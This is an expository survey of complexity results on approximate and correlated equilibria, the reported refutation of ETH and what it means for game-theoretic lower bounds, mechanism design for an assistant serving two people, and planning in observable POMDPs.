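In a two-player game, three steps are enough to find a 1/2-equilibrium:

1. Pick any action $i$ for the first player.
2. Let $j$ be the second player's best response to $i$.
3. Let $k$ be the first player's best response to $j$.

The second player always plays $j$, and the first plays $i$ or $k$ with probability 1/2 each. Each player is making a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

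The best polynomial-time algorithm for two players guarantees an error of about 0.3095, according to Deng and colleagues in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. For three players the best guarantee is about 1/2. A general method extends a guarantee of $\alpha$ for $k$ players to one of $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $k+1$ players, which gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five. An error of 0.31 still allows a player to gain almost a third of the payoff range by deviating, so few users would find these guarantees reassuring.

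### Searching small supports

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that a planner can find an equilibrium of a two-player game to within any fixed error by searching simple strategies. They start from an exact equilibrium $(x,y)$, which must exist even if it is unknown. They draw $k$ actions at random from $x$ and $k$ from $y$, and let each player choose uniformly from their own sample. If $k$ is large enough, every action earns almost the same against the opponent's sample as against the original strategy. Every sampled action was a best response in the original equilibrium, so it is still nearly a best response.

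A standard inequality for random samples shows how large $k$ must be. The chance that one action's payoff shifts by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ actions per player there are $2n$ such payoffs, so a suitable pair of samples exists whenever

$$k>\frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The planner doesn't need to know $(x,y)$, because it can check each pair of samples of this size in turn and stop at the first ε-equilibrium.

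For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,659 samples. This is more than the number of actions, so it doesn't restrict the support. For a million actions the bound rises only to 3,041, which does restrict the support, but the number of possible combinations of samples is still enormous. Even with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, where 67 samples are enough, each player has about $10^{107}$ possible combinations. The three-step method above achieves the same error almost immediately.

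For a fixed ε, the algorithm runs in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is quasi-polynomial and grows much more slowly than exponential time. When $n$ is 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) explains that finding an ε-equilibrium for a fixed ε therefore can't be PPAD-hard in two-player games given as payoff tables, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. This argument fails if ε shrinks as the game grows, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard if ε shrinks like one over a polynomial in $n$.

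### Two people with private preferences

The quasi-polynomial-time method does not carry over to games with private types. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2014) proves that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player Bayesian games with only 14 actions per player. Such a Bayesian game is the one-step form of a game between two humans with private preferences.

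The proof starts from a network of many players, each with two actions. Each player plays a separate small game with each of three neighbors but must choose the same action in all three games. Rubinstein showed that finding an ε-equilibrium of such a network is PPAD-complete, even if the players are split into two groups and each plays only with members of the other group.

In the two-player version, the sister plays for every player on the left and the brother for every player on the right. A line is picked at random, and each sibling learns which player is at their own end of it. That player is the sibling's type. Each sibling then chooses one of that player's two actions.

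A sibling's payoff may depend on their own type and on both actions, but not on the other's type. Each sibling must therefore also announce a color that identifies their player among the neighbors of the player at the other end. Seven colors are enough, so each sibling has 14 actions, two for each color. A sibling who announces the wrong color gets nothing.

Searching small samples is no longer fast, because a strategy specifies an action for every type. With ten types and 14 actions, a player has $14^{10}$ (about 289 billion) deterministic strategies. The required sample size also grows with the number of types $K$, so the search takes time exponential in $K^2$.

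Rubinstein's proof relies on correlated types. Each of the sister's types can occur with only three of the brother's, so each has to predict different behavior from him. If the types are independent and affect only their owner's payoff, all of her types face the same mixture of the brother's actions. A planner can then search small samples of each sibling's *average* behavior and use a linear program to check whether the types can produce it. This takes about $n^{O(\log(nK)/\varepsilon^2)}$ time, which is polynomial in the number of types if the number of actions is fixed. This result is a derivation, not a published theorem. The siblings' preferences are probably correlated, though, since both depend on how their father is doing.

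Rubinstein's theorem shows only that approximation is hard for some constant error. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, found the exact threshold for the looped arithmetic circuits used in many of these proofs. Finding consistent values for a circuit is PPAD-complete if each gate may be wrong by a constant below 1/6, and takes polynomial time if the constant is at least 1/6. They used the polynomial-time result to improve the approximation guarantees for Bayesian games.

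The theorem also requires the error bound to hold for every type. Peng and Rubinstein noted in 2024 that nobody had proved PPAD-hardness when the error is averaged over types. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture should settle this, because it shows that the network problem is hard even if a small fraction of players can gain a lot by deviating. When the average gain is small, only a few types can gain that much.

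### A nearly matching lower bound

For two-player games without private types, the open question was whether a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the quasi-polynomial one of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes at least $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$ time, where $N$ is the number of actions per player. This lower bound almost matches the running time of the quasi-polynomial algorithm.

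The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH), which is that solving End of the Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ when the two circuits have total size $n$. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor polylogarithmic in $n$.

An earlier method from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* shows where the quasi-polynomial bound comes from. Take a network with 10,000 players on each side, and divide each side into 100 blocks of 100. In the two-player game, each player names one block and one of two actions for each member, giving $100\cdot 2^{100}$ choices, or about $2^{107}$. With 30,000 edges and 10,000 pairs of blocks, a random pair shares three edges on average. The payoffs depend on the actions of the network players those edges connect, and side games make both players in the two-player game choose all their blocks about equally often.

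A network of size $n$ becomes a game with $N \approx 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions. If solving the network takes time $2^n$, solving the game takes time about $2^{(\log N)^2} = N^{\log N}$.

This version needs the PCP for PPAD conjecture because, in an approximate equilibrium of the game, the strategies of some of the network's players may be far from best responses. Rubinstein used error-correcting codes to avoid relying on the conjecture. His construction turns End of the Line into the problem of finding an approximate fixed point of a function, and a solution gives the end of a line even if a small fraction of its coordinates are wrong. In the resulting game, each player chooses a point. The first player tries to match the second's point, and the second tries to match the function's output at the first's point, so both can succeed only near a fixed point.

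*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that, assuming both PPAD-ETH and the PCP for PPAD conjecture, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ dependence in the exponent of the running time is essentially optimal if the error ε shrinks slowly as the game grows. Halving the error therefore makes the exponent about four times as large.

With more players, even very loose guarantees can be hard to reach. Deng and colleagues proved that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which the problem requires quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH. In their construction, each player of a new game submits a list of joint actions from an original game. A filter tests the lists over several rounds, and only a player whose list passes every round at full weight earns 1. The average payoff is therefore close to 0. But unless the players' choices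 reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, some list would almost certainly pass, so every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. For ε = 0.9, the hardness result needs more than ten players, because a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees ε = $1-1/p$ for $p$ players.

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

PPAD-ETH is modeled on the original ETH, which OpenAI refuted on October 26, 2026. For any fixed limit on the number of variables per condition, OpenAI's algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a formula with $n$ variables. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the formula's length, its running time is

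$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

ETH requires an exponent of at least $cn$ for some constant $c>0$. Here the exponent divided by $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, so no such constant exists. Anthropic's algorithm has the same bound.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of the method with a small example that has three variables and two conditions, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both conditions. Because the conditions share $x_2$, an algorithm can't count the solutions to each one separately and multiply the counts.

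The method replaces $x_2$ in the second condition with $(1-T)x_2+Tx_3$, where $T$ is a number the algorithm can vary. The scores of all eight assignments then add up to $5-2T$. At $T=1$ the second condition depends only on $x_3$, so the problem splits into two parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to $T=0$ gives 5, the answer to the original problem.

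For large formulas, the algorithm evaluates a higher-degree polynomial at several points where the formula nearly splits, then reconstructs the polynomial's value at zero. Most of the work goes into computing the slopes and handling the few links that remain between the parts. An appendix to OpenAI's paper reaches the best bound by a different method, combining small tables of numbers along a network.

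OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Computational Complexity, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have written simpler proofs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result and that its bound is still low enough to refute ETH.

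The algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated that even the better version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. Dias and Lima found that if the hidden constant in the exponent were 3, the general bound would improve on exhaustive search only for inputs with more than about $10^{126}$ variables.

Fortnow points out in a post on Computational Complexity that the results researchers derived from ETH may still be true. Refuting ETH removes the proof of a lower bound derived from it but does not refute the bound. But some of these bounds have been refuted too. Three-coloring a graph with $N$ points translates into a formula with $3N$ variables, so the new algorithm also solves that problem faster than ETH allowed.

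### Which bounds depended on it

Most of the hardness results about teams and equilibria never used ETH. A completeness proof is a reduction between problems, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not invalidate it. The results that do assume specific running times need closer attention:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best joint policy of a team is NEXP-complete | None | Unchanged |
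| Finding an exact two-player equilibrium, or a constant-error one with private types, is PPAD-complete | None | Unchanged |
| A constant-error equilibrium for two players takes quasi-polynomial time | PPAD-ETH | Assumption not refuted |
| A constant-error equilibrium with nearly the best total takes quasi-polynomial time | ETH | Proof lost, but recoverable from a weaker assumption |
| Approximating the best decision rules of a one-shot team takes quasi-polynomial time | ETH | Proof lost, but probably recoverable |

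Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved the fourth result in 2015. The last is Golowich's theorem on free games, in which two teammates receive independent observations and each acts once.

The main replacement for ETH is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990, before ETH was proposed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to it. SH holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\delta}}$, for any constant $\delta>0$. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't come close to violating this, because it reduces the exponent by less than any fixed power of $n$. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, which researchers proposed after the refutation and which limits 3-SAT algorithms in the same way, but in terms of the number of variables.

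They also proved a general rule for recovering lower bounds under SH. If a reduction turns a formula of size $s$ into a problem of size at most $s^{b+o(1)}$, then SH rules out algorithms with running time $2^{O(L^{1/b-\delta})}$ for every $\delta>0$. This is slightly weaker than the bound under ETH, where a reduction of size proportional to $s^b$ rules out running time $2^{o(L^{1/b})}$. SH therefore can't be used to distinguish bounds that differ only by a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

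The rule also covers reductions that take subexponential time, so it recovers the fourth result in the table. The reduction turns a formula of size $s$ into a game with about $2^{\sqrt s}$ actions. Under SH, finding a nearly best equilibrium therefore takes more than $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ time for every $\delta>0$. Brunner and colleagues do not list this case. Golowich's theorem probably also holds under SH, because its proof uses ETH to rule out algorithms that take time $2^{O(m^{1-\eta})}$ on a problem with $m$ variables per side, and SH gives bounds of this form when a reduction is nearly linear in size.

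SH is also unproved, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists are still debating whether Weak ETH is reasonable. These game results depend on a large part of it, because if an algorithm solved satisfiability in time $2^{\sqrt L}$, a reduction to games with $2^{\sqrt s}$ actions would no longer rule out even a polynomial-time algorithm for those games.

### Whether the PPAD version survives

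The refutation does not apply to PPAD-ETH as originally formulated. As Deng and colleagues point out, the tilde in that definition allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a power of $\log n$, and the new algorithms reduce it by no more than that.

The condition "this string is another end of a line" translates into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size of the circuits. An algorithm for 3-SAT can then find an end by fixing one bit at a time. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm therefore solves End of the Line in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which refutes any stricter hypothesis that the problem requires time $2^{cn}$.

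The same translation shows that PPAD-ETH is a stronger assumption than SH. A 3-SAT algorithm with running time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for example, would refute both SH and PPAD-ETH. But SH does not imply PPAD-ETH, since End of the Line could be easy even if satisfiability is hard. Assuming only SH therefore does not give the quasi-polynomial bound for finding an arbitrary ε-equilibrium.

Rubinstein's main evidence for PPAD-ETH was that an algorithm needs exponentially many steps if it can only run the circuits and look at their outputs. This evidence now looks weaker because satisfiability has a similar lower bound for algorithms that can only test assignments, and OpenAI's algorithm avoids it by using the structure of the formula.

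Rubinstein's reduction works with weaker assumptions. It produces a game with $N=2^{n^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions, so it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if End of the Line takes time $2^{n^{\alpha}}$ for some constant $\alpha > 1/2$. If $\alpha=0.75$, for instance, finding an approximate equilibrium takes roughly $N^{\sqrt{\log N}}$ time. A polynomial-time algorithm would remain possible only if End of the Line had an algorithm that improved on exhaustive search far more than the new 3-SAT algorithms do.

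### Learning to correlate

Peng and Rubinstein's 2024 results on correlated equilibria rely on an even weaker assumption, that some problem in PPAD has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. The results concern players who learn by playing the same game repeatedly.

These learning methods use no central planner. Each player updates their own policy after every round, based on how well their options would have done. If every player eventually does almost as well as they would have with their best fixed policy, the record of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because it recommends a policy to each player, and no player can gain by using any rule that replaces recommended policies with others. In the version that Peng and Rubinstein study, each player receives one recommendation before the game, covering every type or situation they might face.

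For one-step Bayesian games with $n$ actions, they found a method that reaches an ε-correlated equilibrium in

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$$

rounds, however many types the players have. Earlier methods treated each complete policy as one option. A player with $K$ types has $n^K$ of these, which added a factor of $K$ inside the parentheses. Peng and Rubinstein instead let each type learn separately. This works because a player's choices don't affect how often each type occurs, and it keeps the error small for every type, including rare ones.

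The dependence on ε is still severe. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the expression in parentheses is about 230. Raising it to the tenth power gives about $4\times10^{23}$ rounds, even if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1.

In extensive-form games, where players act over several steps, the number of rounds has to grow with the size of the game. Let $|\mathcal I|$ be the number of different situations in which players may have to act. Peng and Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, polynomial-time learning methods need at least

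$$2^{(\log_2|\mathcal I|)^{1-o(1)}}$$

rounds in some three-player games, even to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is close to $|\mathcal I|$ itself in the exponent's leading term. For a fixed ε, existing methods need a number of rounds polynomial in $|\mathcal I|$, so the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

The proof repeats a hard Bayesian game many times within one long game. After $R$ rounds of learning, the record of play is a mixture of $R$ joint policies, each of which has the players randomize independently. If $R$ is small, the players can soon work out from earlier repetitions which policy they are following. From then on their actions are effectively independent, so their play must be close to a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the hard game, which is PPAD-hard to find. A third player competes with one of the other two in each repetition, so that threats about later repetitions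 cannot sustain play that is far from equilibrium.

The lower bound limits how quickly players can learn, but it does not make approximate correlated equilibria hard to compute from a game tree, because a polynomial number of rounds is enough for any fixed ε. If the game is given as tables, that number of rounds can be far too large, because $|\mathcal I|$ can grow exponentially with the horizon.

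## Mediators, commitment and shared information

Peng and Rubinstein's learners correlate their behavior without anyone arranging it. A planner can arrange this correlation directly by adding a trusted mediator who tells each player what to do. Planning can also become easier if the assistant commits to a policy in advance or if the players share their observations. All three changes require something the original game does not provide, and some of the resulting algorithms are fast only relative to the size of the whole game tree.

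### Recommendations from a mediator

In a one-shot game, the mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a publicly known distribution $x$ and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying, even after hearing the recommendation. For every player $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$, this means

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} x(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\ge 0.$$

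A coarse correlated equilibrium has to deter only players who deviate before they hear anything.

The coin toss that decides which sibling phones the care agency also meets the stricter condition. The sibling the mediator tells to call gets 0.8 by calling and 0 by refusing. The other sibling gets 1 by not calling and 0.8 by also calling, so both obey.

Computing a correlated equilibrium avoids Nash's fixed-point problem because the planner can fix the players' behavior by assuming that everyone obeys. The only unknown is then $x$, and the constraints are linear in $x$. The total payoff is also linear in $x$, so a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium as easily as any other.

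In a game with several steps, a player has exponentially many policies, and the timing of the mediator's recommendations matters. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, each player receives a complete policy at the start. The sister's instruction for Friday may therefore reveal to her on Monday what her brother has been told to do. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, by von Stengel and Forges (2008), introduced a version in which the mediator still chooses every move before the game but reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the situation it applies to. The sister then has less information to exploit, so more distributions qualify as equilibria.

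Huang and von Stengel's algorithm finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Finding the best one also takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. Von Stengel and Forges proved that chance moves make this problem NP-hard.

The earlier graph-coloring game shows where this hardness comes from. The mediator must choose a color for every point in advance, without knowing which points the two teammates will see. It can guarantee a perfect score only if three colors are enough for the graph. Incentives don't cause the difficulty, since the teammates would willingly follow the mediator's instructions.

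Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium is no harder than NP for any number of players. The normal-form version is harder. They proved that it is PSPACE-hard when the number of players can grow, and built small games in which every best equilibrium mixes exponentially many joint policies. In one-shot games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, but the opposite is probably true in game trees.

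Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find even one normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) studies the same question for games with a visible state. It argues that this equilibrium suits a mediator who gives out complete policies before deployment and then takes no further part.

### A mediator who listens and remembers

If the players in the coloring game could tell the mediator which points they saw, it could easily give them the same color for the same point and different colors for neighboring points, whether or not the graph has a valid coloring.

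In a communication equilibrium, each player sends the mediator a message before each action. The message may be false or empty. The mediator replies with a recommendation that can depend on all the messages it has received from all players. No player can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying its recommendations, or both.

Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that an optimal communication equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. They use the revelation principle, which states that any outcome a mediator can achieve can also be achieved when players report everything honestly and obey the mediator. A planner can therefore fix the players' behavior as honest and obedient and search only for the mediator's policy.

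One approach adds the mediator to the game as an extra player. The mediator's policy has to deter each player from deviating alone, so the new game needs no branches in which two players deviate. The new game only has to track the true position in the original game and what the one deviating player has claimed. This gives a linear program whose size is proportional to the product of the number of players, the number of nodes in the game tree and the number of sequences of moves.

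For game trees, the results so far are:

| Type of equilibrium | Finding one | Finding the best |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| Normal-form correlated | Open | PSPACE-hard with many players |
| Extensive-form correlated | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Communication | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

All of these results express running time as a function of the size of the game tree. The earlier five-step game with two actions and two observations per player has a tree of about 1.1 million nodes, and each player has 683 sequences. The linear program's size is already on the order of three billion.

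A mediator that listens to the players still makes finding the best equilibrium easier when the game is given as tables. If the horizon is polynomial, the best equilibrium with such a mediator can be found in exponential time by writing out the game tree and solving a linear program. By contrast, finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium is NEXP-hard for these games, because in a team game it amounts to finding the best joint policy. (Both statements are derivations, not published theorems.) Even with a listening mediator, the problem is PSPACE-hard, since a POMDP is a one-player game.

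*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the game is given as tables and every player sees the state, even if only one player's actions affect the state.

A mediator that listens to the players does not always produce better outcomes, because they can mislead it about the situation they have reached. They cannot do this in an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. In two of Zhang and Sandholm's test games, a version of Battleship and a negotiation with a customs sheriff, communication equilibria allow only one pair of payoffs, the worst pair that an extensive-form correlated equilibrium can produce. In a ridesharing game, however, the mediator can usefully pass information between drivers, and the best total payoff rises from 7.176 to 7.594.

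If a sibling can show the assistant a bill or keep quiet about it, but can't forge one, then the sibling can't lie about the bill and the planner has fewer deviations to deter. When all private information can be proved this way, Zhang and Sandholm call the result a full-certification equilibrium. The linear program for finding one grows almost in proportion to the size of the game tree. On a ridesharing game with 229,888 endings, their programs for full certification took at most about 12 seconds, while those for communication equilibria ran out of memory.

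### Incentive constraints for two people

When an assistant asks two people for their preferences and then acts alone, the mediator's problem is small enough to write out. Suppose Ana's weight on paperclips is either $\alpha=0.7$ or $\alpha'=0.3$, and Ben's is either $\beta=0.45$ or $\beta'=0.1$. Let $p$ be the probability of each combination, and let $x(o\mid\alpha,\beta)$ be the probability that the assistant makes batch $o$ after reports of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If Ana's true weight is $\alpha$ but she reports $\hat\alpha$, her expected utility when Ben reports $\beta$ is

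$$U_A(\hat\alpha,\beta;\alpha)=\sum_o x(o\mid\hat\alpha,\beta)\,u_A(o;\alpha).$$

Ben's utility $U_B(\alpha,\hat\beta;\beta)$ has the same form. Each person has two types, and neither type may gain by imitating the other, which gives four constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
p(\alpha,\beta)U_A(\alpha,\beta;\alpha)+p(\alpha,\beta')U_A(\alpha,\beta';\alpha)&\ge p(\alpha,\beta)U_A(\alpha',\beta;\alpha)+p(\alpha,\beta')U_A(\alpha',\beta';\alpha),\\
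p(\alpha',\beta)U_A(\alpha',\beta;\alpha')+p(\alpha',\beta')U_A(\alpha',\beta';\alpha')&\ge p(\alpha',\beta)U_A(\alpha,\beta;\alpha')+p(\alpha',\beta')U_A(\alpha,\beta';\alpha'),\\
p(\alpha,\beta)U_B(\alpha,\beta;\beta)+p(\alpha',\beta)U_B(\alpha',\beta;\beta)&\ge p(\alpha,\beta)U_B(\alpha,\beta';\beta)+p(\alpha',\beta)U_B(\alpha',\beta';\beta),\\
p(\alpha,\beta')U_B(\alpha,\beta';\beta')+p(\alpha',\beta')U_B(\alpha',\beta';\beta')&\ge p(\alpha,\beta')U_B(\alpha,\beta;\beta')+p(\alpha',\beta')U_B(\alpha',\beta;\beta').
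\end{aligned}$$

The utilities and the prior are known numbers, so everything is linear in the probabilities $x$. If Ana and Ben also had two actions each and received recommendations, each type could combine either report with any of four ways of responding to the recommendation. Ruling out the seven dishonest or disobedient combinations for each of the four types would take 28 constraints.

Suppose all four combinations of weights are equally likely. The assistant would like to make the batch with the highest total every time:

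| Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Batch with the highest total | Best rule that keeps both honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 90 paperclips (103.5) | 50 of each with probability 18/19, otherwise 90 paperclips |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 90 staples (108) | 90 staples |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 90 staples (112.5) | 90 staples |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 90 staples (144) | 90 staples |

Under the rule in the third column, Ben would lie if his weight were 0.45. When Ana's weight is 0.7, reporting 0.1 gets him staples, worth 49.5 to him, instead of paperclips, worth 40.5. The linear program replaces most of the paperclips in the first row with the mixed batch, which raises his payoff from reporting honestly to 49.5. This lowers the average total from 117 to about 116.2. If the assistant could pay people, it could instead give Ben 9 for an honest report in that case and keep making paperclips.

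The program needs a separate set of probabilities for every combination of reports. If each person has ten possible types, two people can produce 100 combinations and ten people can produce ten billion.

### Binding the assistant to a policy

The lottery in the first row works only if Ben trusts the assistant to carry it out. Once Ana and Ben have honestly reported 0.7 and 0.45, the assistant knows that 90 paperclips would give a higher total than the mixed batch. If it reconsidered at this point, it would always make paperclips, and Ben would expect that and lie in his report.

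Economists call the design of such binding rules mechanism design, or dynamic mechanism design if the rules cover many steps. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) studies a version in which a principal chooses the actions and a single agent sees the state. The principal, in the usual economic sense, is the party who commits, so here the assistant is the principal and the human is the agent. At each step the agent reports the state, truthfully or not, and the principal acts according to a rule it announced in advance. The two may value the outcomes differently.

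Zhang and Conitzer give the example of a company that manages a research group from its annual reports. If the company raises pay after every report of good progress, the group will always report good progress. If it promises a bonus for a successful product and allows hiring only after a report of poor progress, the group may report poor progress in order to hire. Because each rule can create a new reason to lie, Zhang and Conitzer compute all the rules at once.

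The linear program has a variable for each combination of reported history, state and action, which gives the probability that the history is reported and that state and action follow. Flow constraints make these probabilities consistent with the transitions. The incentive constraints only need to rule out lying at a single step and reporting honestly afterward, because if no such lie helps, a longer pattern of lies doesn't help either. The program covers rules with or without payments.

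The running time is polynomial in $|S|^T$ and $|A|^T$, and so in the size of the tables for any constant horizon $T$. With 11 states and four actions, there are 87,164 of these variables for three steps but about $2.8\times10^{16}$ for ten. When the horizon can grow, the running time is therefore polynomial only in the size of the tree.

Zhang and Conitzer also proved that for long horizons it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 of the principal's best possible utility, even with one agent. One way to derive this limit uses a 3-SAT formula. The state contains a random clause of the formula, and only the agent sees which one. The principal then sets the variables one by one. If the clause ends up true, the principal earns 1 and the agent loses 1.

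A principal who could see the clause would make it true every time. But the agent wants it to be false and can always pretend to have a different clause, so its reports don't help the principal. The principal's best strategy is to choose an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of them can.

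Zhang and Conitzer showed that rules based only on the current report and the time can be arbitrarily worse than rules that use the whole history, and the best such rule is just as hard to approximate. Planning is easier if the agent cares only about immediate rewards. The best rule then needs only the time, the current state, and the previous state and action, and the running time grows linearly with the horizon.

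Allowing randomization can also make the best mechanism easier to compute. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014), a seller offers a buyer one item now and another later. After hearing what the buyer would pay for the first item, the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for each. Finding the most profitable deterministic rule is NP-hard even in this small problem. If the seller may use lotteries, a linear program finds the best rule. According to Zhang and Conitzer, this program has polynomial size when the numbers of buyers and periods are constant and the buyers' valuations are independent. Papadimitriou and colleagues also considered a seller who cannot make binding contracts, and found that the best randomized mechanism then requires several rounds of costless messages.

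### When private information comes out after each step

The agent in the formula game can mislead the principal for the whole game because the principal never learns the clause. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) studied games in which all hidden information is revealed at the end of each step, which they call hindsight observability.

Their model is otherwise broader than Zhang and Conitzer's. The principal and the agent both have private observations and both act. At each step, the agent reports an observation, the principal recommends an action to the agent, and then both choose their actions. The principal commits beforehand to a policy that can depend on the whole history.

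The number of histories is still exponential, but once the state is public, the past affects the future only through the last step's outcome and whatever the principal has promised the agent. The algorithm therefore works backward and computes, for each outcome, all pairs of future payoffs the principal can produce for itself and the agent. These pairs form a convex region, which the algorithm approximates by a polygon.

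Suppose the assistant serves Ana and Ben for two weeks. Ana's weight is always 0.7, while Ben's is 0.45 or 0.1 with equal probability each week and becomes known when the week ends. Two of the possible plans for the second week are:

- **The honest rule from the table above.** The expected total is about 104.1, and Ben expects 65.25.
- **Ninety paperclips whatever Ben reports.** The expected total is 87.75, and Ben expects 24.75.

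The assistant can promise Ben the first plan if he is honest in the first week and threaten the second plan if he lies. He would gain 9 now by lying but lose 40.5 later, so he tells the truth. The assistant can then make the batch with the highest total in the first week without a lottery. It still needs the lottery in the second week because there is no later week in which to reward honesty or punish a lie.

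For any error $\varepsilon$, Gan and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the principal's best without writing out the tree. Its running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the tables, even for long horizons. If the players do not know the transition probabilities, a learning version keeps the total shortfall over $N$ repetitions of the game to roughly $N^{2/3}$, which matches a known lower bound.

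The theorem requires both the principal and the agent to see the history. If the agent doesn't, the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the principal observes everything. The theorem also covers only one agent, so an extension to several agents would have to keep track of a promise to each.

The condition fits private facts better than private preferences. A bill or a medical result may show by Friday whether the sister's report on Monday was accurate. But how much she values visiting hours may never become known, and in an assistance game $\theta$ can stay private throughout the game.

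### Observations that are informative enough

Sharing helps only if the shared observations are useful. If the siblings tell each other everything, their team problem becomes a POMDP, which is still PSPACE-complete to solve. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a condition that makes POMDPs much easier to solve approximately.

Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs about the state, and let $\mathbb{O}^{\top}b$ be the probabilities of the observations that belief $b$ predicts. The POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

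$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^{\top}b-\mathbb{O}^{\top}b'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences, so if two beliefs are far apart, the observation probabilities under them must also differ. In the earlier example, the father skips a meal with probability 0.6 when unwell and 0.1 when well, so the condition holds with $\gamma=0.6-0.1=0.5$. In the POMDP from the PSPACE-hardness proof, the agent never learns anything about the hidden clause, so no positive $\gamma$ works.

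The condition guarantees that a planner can forget the distant past. Suppose two planners disagree about how the father was last month but have read the same reports since. Golowich and colleagues proved that if one planner starts from the correct belief and the other treats all states as equally likely, then after $t$ steps the expected distance between their beliefs is at most

$$(1-\gamma^4)^t\,|S|.$$

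With two states and $\gamma=0.5$, this falls below 0.1 after 47 steps. A policy can therefore ignore everything older than a certain window and still be nearly optimal. Counting the possible windows gives the running time

$$T\,\bigl(|\Omega|\,|A|\bigr)^{C\log(|S|T/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasi-polynomial in the tables when $\gamma$ is constant, and the transitions can be anything. The algorithm slows down quickly as observations become less reliable, since halving $\gamma$ makes the exponent at least 16 times as large.

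The requirement can fail even when every pair of states produces different distributions of observations. Suppose the father's first condition always produces a high reading, his second always a low one, and his third either with equal probability. Any two of these conditions are easy to tell apart over time, but an even mixture of the first two predicts the same readings as the third, so the requirement fails. It can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

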